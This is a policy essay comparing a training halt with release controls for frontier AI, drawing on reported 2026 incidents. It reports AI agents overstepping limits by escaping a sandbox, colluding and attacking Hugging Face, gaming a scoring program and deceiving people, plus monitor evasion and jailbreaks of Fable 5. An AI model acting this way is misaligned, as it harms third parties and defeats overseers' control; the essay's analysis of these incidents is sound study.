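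The US and China would first have to know where the chips were. Any agreement would have this problem, but it grows as factories make more chips. If a shipment disappeared in the US, China would have to believe that the Americans had really lost it.

The two governments would then have to agree on what people could do with the chips. They could allow existing models to run and forbid further training, which is already a kind of halt. Even then, existing models could help researchers build better tools for using them, and users could split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked acceptable. Anything more permissive would need shared safety standards, and no tests can currently show that a model will not go rogue. Each country would prefer tests that favoured its own models, and the two might disagree about what "safe" means. Krueger sees each of these judgements as another way the agreement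 could fail.

Finally, Krueger compares how much warning of a breach governments would get under controls and under a halt. If chips and models remained in use, a government could renounce the agreement and start misusing them at once. It might fine-tune an existing model in days, though training a stronger one might take months. If the whole supply chain were gone, the offender would have to rebuild it, and the others would probably have years to negotiate before anyone considered war. This is Krueger's best argument, because better safety tests would not weaken it. But it depends on a halt that leaves no large stock of working chips, which is much more drastic than a ban on large training runs.

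The AI Futures Project's proposals lend some support to the rest. The group sets out several ways to slow American developers, starting with the simplest, a temporary pause. Its ideal is a legal limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger at each company. That would allow progress where it was safe, but the assessors would need skill and good judgement. Companies would pressure them, and a government could use their verdicts to punish a company it disliked. A pause is cruder, but it leaves less room for dispute.

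One reader replied to Krueger that testing has its own advantage in visibility because it lets commercial companies develop AI in the open, while a pause would leave development to rogue actors and secret projects. The reader also thought that the US and China would accept independent safety reviews far sooner than an end to the production of advanced chips, and that increasingly strict reviews might be the best way to stop AI development if AI proved unsafe. David Manheim, who agrees with Krueger on most of these topics, answered that treaties, regulation and research can complement one another. Krueger also treats them as compatible. He thinks a halt would free each country to regulate AI according to its own values without worrying about its competitiveness.

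Krueger sets political difficulties aside because he thinks people should first be clear about what ought to happen. That is a sensible way to design a policy, but it limits what his comparison can prove. He compares an international halt with international regulation, and requires both to achieve an acceptable level of risk. People who prefer chokepoints usually compare an international halt with national controls that no rival has to accept, and they may settle for a smaller reduction in risk. Krueger could therefore be right that a halt is technically simpler for the same degree of safety, even if their controls are easier to adopt.

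His argument is a stronger objection to a different view, that countries should negotiate safety standards for advanced AI rather than a halt because a halt would be too hard to enforce between them. Countries that could not verify a halt would have even more trouble verifying the standards.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has already stopped training some of its most advanced models twice. In July 2026, thousands of its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a sandbox, a test environment with no internet access. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules.

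The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. It applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on 18 August. Right after the attack, the company had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's account mentions no pause in pretraining.

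The new safeguards failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept working, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

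Training resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted 11 days at most. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes and fixed the flaws the agents found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported in November that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

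These pauses show that it is technically feasible for a leading developer to stop frontier training in days, keep serving its customers and start again without obvious ruin. Release controls could not have replaced the pauses, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still training and testing them. OpenAI evidently had uses for both kinds of restraint at once. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September, during the second pause, the company also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

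The pauses are much weaker evidence about a halt across the industry. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause, what the pause covered and when the problem was over. Reuters reported that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, had not verified its repairs by late October. OpenAI paused each time because of a security failure that engineers could try to fix in a week or two. A halt that lasted until researchers could align superintelligence would have no such obvious end, and its costs would keep growing.

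Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow it in August either. Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping", since both companies were only slowing or pausing some of their work. If one company can pause while another decides it doesn't need to, an industry-wide halt will require a law or a binding agreement.

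### The law and politics of a halt

In 2023 Villasenor found no federal or state body with clear authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission exists partly to protect competition, so it would be odd for it to make competitors stop and restart at the same time. Congress has broad but limited power over commerce. Companies also had a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment, which protects the receipt of information, gives them a right to train models on lawfully obtained data. Any moratorium would have faced an immediate court challenge.

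Most of this is an argument for legislation. If Congress passed a halt, it would no longer matter which agency could order one, but the constitutional challenge would remain. Release controls might also face a constitutional challenge, because a company could claim that publishing a model's weights is free speech.

The political obstacles are greater. Trump has ruled out slowing down, and Amodei has said that even slight restrictions put trillions of dollars of capital against him. Londoño doesn't dispute the government's authority but thinks a pause would be one of the country's biggest mistakes. The proposed controls on testing and release are politically easier, partly because leading AI companies support them.

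*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them if they get in its way. Karpf is particularly sceptical of outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without such backing will either be hopelessly outmatched or end up applying for jobs at the companies they are watching. A control can be politically easy because it requires little of the firms it covers, and tightening it enough to replace a halt would presumably lose some of their support.

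Political feasibility can also change faster than verification technology. In January 2026 Amodei thought that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, but by September he was proposing one. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A law requiring this, with a regulator who could reject the documents, would let the government halt training one run at a time.

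## Controlling who may use a finished model

For most of AI's commercial history, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and asked OpenAI to hold back its own.

### Forms of release control

The mildest control is testing before release, in which the developer or outsiders measure what a model can do and try to defeat its safeguards. Testing limits use only if someone is willing to act on the results. A developer can also stage access, starting with a small group and admitting more people as confidence grows, or vet its customers and sell a powerful model only to those with a good reason to use it. The first group in a staged release usually consists of vetted customers.

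A developer can let everyone use a model but block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how this works for Claude Fable 5, one of the two models the company had to withdraw. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation. If a classifier detects what looks like help with a cyberattack, it blocks the answer and a weaker model takes over. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Stricter settings stop more attacks but also frustrate more customers.

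Users can sometimes word a request so that it gets past the safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Repeated attempts can defeat even a very good filter. If the filter blocks a trick 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Someone therefore has to notice the failed attempts and close the account. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

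The most drastic control is withdrawing a model that people already use. A company can easily withdraw a hosted model because the weights never leave its servers, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Copies of an open-weight model keep working whatever its developer does, and their owners can remove any built-in filters.

### Claude Mythos Preview

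Anthropic imposed the first restriction of 2026 itself, without a government order. In April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The company gave the model to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers exploited them. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

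A halt to training would not have provided this benefit, because the partners needed the model to find the flaws. But the programme excluded everyone else, including security teams that could have used the same help.

Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start of about three months before a competitor caught up. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, and needed only about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI began selling the model to the public, with safeguards, on 9 July. Anthropic had also kept developing its own models, and had a successor to Mythos Preview on the market by 9 June.

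### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released that successor in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

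Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026).

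Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. That evening the company disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to this. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other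 countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that officials had described it only verbally. When the company tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If that is right, the order denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging how dangerous the jailbreak was.

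The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government could approve its few users by name. On 30 June, 18 days after the order took effect, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

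In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

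The public lost access to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company lost nearly three weeks of sales just after filing for a stock market listing. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Some disruption continued after the order ended, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine programming.

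The order covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. It did not restrict training. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended. By September it was selling Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", a category that AWS (2026) says has extra rules on data retention, safety review and access.

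### Whether using a model is an export

Export law was an unusual basis for this order. The law covers technology as well as physical goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

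Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Regulations under that act let Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner in the world, regardless of country or purpose. It also raises the more basic problem that someone who prompts a model and reads its answer may not have received an export.

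In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department held that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

The government could reply that using a model is a way of acquiring it, because rivals can distil it, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exclude that version. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not make every answer an export of the model.

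Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for something like a cyberweapon. This might justify a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers. Controlling the weights would be on firmer legal ground, but customers never receive them, so it would not restrict public use. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

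Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court had little time to rule. Advocates of release controls often assume that governments can impose them under existing law. The government succeeded in June because Anthropic obeyed at once, but a company that went to court first might have a good chance of winning.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

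Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order with a gentler procedure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to select.

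A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI.

The procedure is a narrow safety measure. It selects models using tests related to cyberattacks, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous for some other reason. It also lasts at most thirty days, and the developer can use the model internally during that time.

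OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first test of this approach, before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

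OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to roughly 20 partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company suggested names and the government gave feedback. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve (Quartz, 2026).

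On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the government had given OpenAI permission to release the model publicly. OpenAI did so on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed Axios' description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The delay hurt OpenAI much less than the June order had hurt Anthropic, because OpenAI had never put the model on general sale and no customers lost a tool they relied on. OpenAI still objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company used the time to continue testing the model's safeguards, which it had already subjected to over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks. Training also continued, and the attack on Hugging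 Face followed later in July.

### Leverage over companies

The White House official was right that the executive order made testing voluntary, but a company that knows how the government has treated other AI companies has good reason to volunteer. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. In October he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

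Critics say the arrangement amounts to licensing without the protections a licensing law would normally include. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials can favour one company over another, and the company that loses out may never learn the reason.

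Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale, even though Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report.

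Officials may have acted out of concern about safety. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters, so officials could reasonably have been alarmed to learn that someone had got past the filters. Their request to OpenAI two weeks later also suggests that they were concerned about powerful models in general. But the government treated the two companies very differently, and Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government ownership stake. A government that owned shares in one developer while deciding when its competitors could sell their products would have a conflict of interest.

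In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing rules. They wanted to know what evidence Commerce had, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, and what a company had to do to get a restriction lifted. Anthropic and its partners have proposed a standard that would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure.

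The government finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Congress could replace these arrangements with a law. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

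Developers can misuse release controls too. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited how much Fable 5 would help with AI development, then backed down after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". One purpose of a halt is to slow the use of AI to build better AI. But a developer that does this by filtering its customers' requests can still use the full model for its own research, which gives it an advantage over everyone else.

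### What release controls do to the race

The June order showed that a government can remove a frontier model from public use worldwide within hours. That is much faster than anyone could negotiate a halt, and it would be valuable in an emergency caused by public use of a hosted model. But it does little to prevent stronger models from being built, which is the first function of a halt. The order left Fable 5's weights intact, and Anthropic was free to train a better model while the public could not use Fable 5.

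The order had slightly more effect on internal use. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, for two weeks in the case of Mythos 5, while their American colleagues could keep using them. A government could write an order that covered all staff, but it would then be regulating internal deployment, and export law would be an even stranger basis for doing that.

Release controls work best against distillation, because a rival cannot collect answers from a model it cannot access. Withdrawing a model or limiting it to 20 known partners therefore prevents most distillation of that model for as long as the restriction lasts. The weights remain on the company's servers, however, and someone could still try to steal them.

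These controls gained little time. Project Glasswing gave defenders about three months to repair software, the order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview. These periods were useful for fixing particular flaws but were far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. The developers also kept advancing during them, and rivals abroad did not have to slow down.

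A much longer ban on releases might slow training indirectly, because companies that cannot sell new models will find it harder to pay for the next ones. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt new deployments across the industry. Ball speculated that some people who fear AI might welcome the June order for that reason. But until money ran short, a ban might speed up the work the government was trying to restrain. A company with fewer customers could move some of its inference chips to research, unless the government also controlled how the chips were used.

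## Dangers that arise before a model is released

The strongest argument against relying on release controls is that a company barred from selling a new model can still use it. Once the model is trained, someone can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, it can act against its developer's wishes, and the developer can use it to build something more powerful. None of this requires a release, so a rule about releases cannot prevent it.

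METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made most of this argument in January 2025. Many companies' safety policies at the time relied on testing models before release, much as carmakers crash-test cars. That approach makes sense for cars because they endanger hardly anyone until somebody drives them. METR thought a powerful model was more like a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories have to contain long before anyone makes a product from it.

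METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than deployment. A developer can end the danger from customers by cutting off their access, and the danger from its own staff by stopping internal use. But a thief can steal the weights for as long as they exist. The developer could delete every copy, but few companies would want to do that because training a frontier model is so expensive. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion.

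### A company that never sells its best model

If a company trained a model far stronger than any other, told nobody, and used it only for its own research, there would be no customers to vet and no release to stage or postpone. An order to withdraw the model from sale would have no effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they publicly deploy a frontier model, so this company would never have to publish one. Secrecy would keep outsiders from distilling the model, but they could still steal it, and the company could use it to build the next one.

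A company could keep its best model for itself without running out of money, because it could still sell its older models. Delaney and Acharya explain that it might want to do this because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if competitors don't have it. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the public would have to wait months for it.

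Competition also pushes companies to release their models. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on one hacking test within about three months, so a company that withholds a model for a year may lose customers and gain little. Companies therefore seem unlikely, for now, to keep models secret permanently. But people inside the company normally have access several months before the public does, which may be long enough to matter.

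The example doesn't prove that training has to stop. METR wanted developers to test models earlier, monitor their use inside the company, secure the weights, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers, all of which they could do while training continued. METR also wanted them to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle, which comes close to a conditional halt. It still considered tests before release necessary because they can prevent harm by customers.

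### What METR found inside four companies

In early 2025 much of this was still a prediction. A year later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

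METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy and stealth. When tasks were hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

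The companies' monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour, but its quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, as it can monitor the written reasoning of a model that reasons in writing.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running once the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

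This supports the claim that a model can act against its developer before release, but it also suggests that the developers were still well able to regain control. The assessment may have been too favorable to the companies, because each could redact its own information or quietly drop out. METR also admits that its need for good relations with them influenced some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions.

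### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, an attack by OpenAI's agents gave a much more concrete demonstration, and it later led the company to pause some of its training. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

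On 8 July, OpenAI started testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment but joined it anyway. These numbers are approximate because the records were not quite complete and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of them.

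The agents gained nothing from the attack. They already had the answers they needed but thought the scoring program would check how they got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the program did not check this.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have examined it. The first signs appeared during training, when an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents messaging each other and gaining forbidden access to the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI detected the wider intrusion only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack.

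Release controls were in force for part of this time. On 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its government-approved preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents obtained administrator access to a server inside the company. They rebuilt their message board on 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale. Officials had focused on whether customers could misuse one model, while a different model was getting around the limits on its training and testing. GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller part in the attack, running with fewer safeguards than the public version.

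Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem. This is right about the research model. More generally, the danger came partly from how OpenAI ran its tests and handled warnings, which nobody can discover by questioning a finished model from outside.

A training halt that began in the spring would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI would not have trained the research model. A halt that began on 1 July might not have, since the company could have kept testing the models it already had. Better isolation would have prevented the attack without a halt. The incident is therefore good evidence against relying on release controls alone, but weaker evidence that a halt is necessary.

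The agents did little damage, although they obtained some private data. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same disregard for limits might be able to take over the entire internet using a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, but he also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

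### The gap between internal and public models

Another objection to release controls is that, besides missing some dangers, they can make things worse by widening the gap between the models companies have and those the public can use. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, which appeared soon after the government's June orders, makes this argument and tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless development and internal use slow down too.

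The argument starts from a cycle in which a company uses a model internally to help build a stronger successor, then releases the successor. If the successor can take over the world and has that goal, it does so. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next model. In this picture, the catastrophe happens after a release, so release seems the right moment to intervene.

The author thinks waiting until release to block a dangerous model would usually be too late. A model that automates AI research can determine the goals of its successor, so the critical mistake is to hand the research to a model that is misaligned or that serves only a few people. Its successor might then behave well in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to block its release. It might also escape or someone might steal it. Even without any of this, a company in a race would find it hard to keep such a useful product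 off the market.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Voters and officials know only older models, so they may not respond in time to what the newest can do. Fewer people have access to the most powerful AI, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models. Giving access to only a few selected partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, probably misses most of the benefits of a full release.

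The main example is Mythos. AI Futures Project says that Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. The author didn't think Mythos posed a significant risk of global catastrophe and would have released it soon after training. The gap is slightly shorter if one counts Fable 5, which reached the public 105 days after internal use of Mythos began, although the June order soon interrupted access.

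A delay before release matters more as research speeds up. If AI doubled the pace of progress, a four-month delay would leave the public as far behind as an eight-month delay would have before. Anthropic may be close to that point. In a public document in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, using a private version of that document, calculated a factor of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators.

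The case against release is strongest for misuse, and AI Futures Project takes it seriously. Delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger for some weeks or months. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because public use also reveals risks and gives more defenders access to good tools. The effect may also differ between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a developer can more easily make its model refuse to help with them without hindering defenders.

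If misuse were the only concern, the best policy might be to keep the gap wide on purpose, so that defenders always had better models than attackers. The author thinks this would take great discipline and cost a lot of money. It would also create an overhang, as any long delay to releases does.

Release also lets other companies use the model for their own research or distil it, which brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. The author considers this plausibly the largest disadvantage of release but guesses that the benefits still outweigh it. Nobody has measured the benefits or the disadvantage.

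The argument also assumes that people respond better when they can use the latest models. But some of the alarm in 2026 came from the Hugging Face attack, which the public learned about because the companies disclosed it. No customer had ever used the model mainly responsible. Honest disclosure could therefore close part of the gap without a release, although companies decide how much to disclose, and a written report is easier to ignore than a product.

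A halt to training would avoid the dilemma, since the public could catch up while the companies had no newer models to use. People who want training to continue need another way to control what happens inside the companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies would let outsiders observe training and internal use without waiting for a release. Anthropic has started doing this voluntarily. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment. Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive information from what they publish.

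METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern if one wants to slow the race. But the redactions leave outsiders with little to check.

METR could at least publish its main conclusions, which differed in part from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. No test before release would have shown this, because it depended on how much the models were speeding up work inside Anthropic.

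In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine its models during training and internal use. One of them, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Another, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

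Evaluators alone don't limit deployment or development. If the secretive company in the thought experiment had to let them in, outsiders might learn that its model existed, but the company could keep using it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. If a regulator could stop a training run because of those findings, the evaluators would be helping to enforce a limit on development.

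### Tests before internal use and security for the weights

A government could also require a company to test a model before its own staff use it widely. METR recommended this as a minimum in 2025. This is an ordinary deployment control, because the company may train the model but has to pass a test before using it. In the thought experiment, it would be the first rule to affect the secret model.

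A regulator deciding whether a company could use its newest model for research would need better tests than those done before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on extra information from Anthropic. The regulator would need a more confident answer than this, and would need it sooner.

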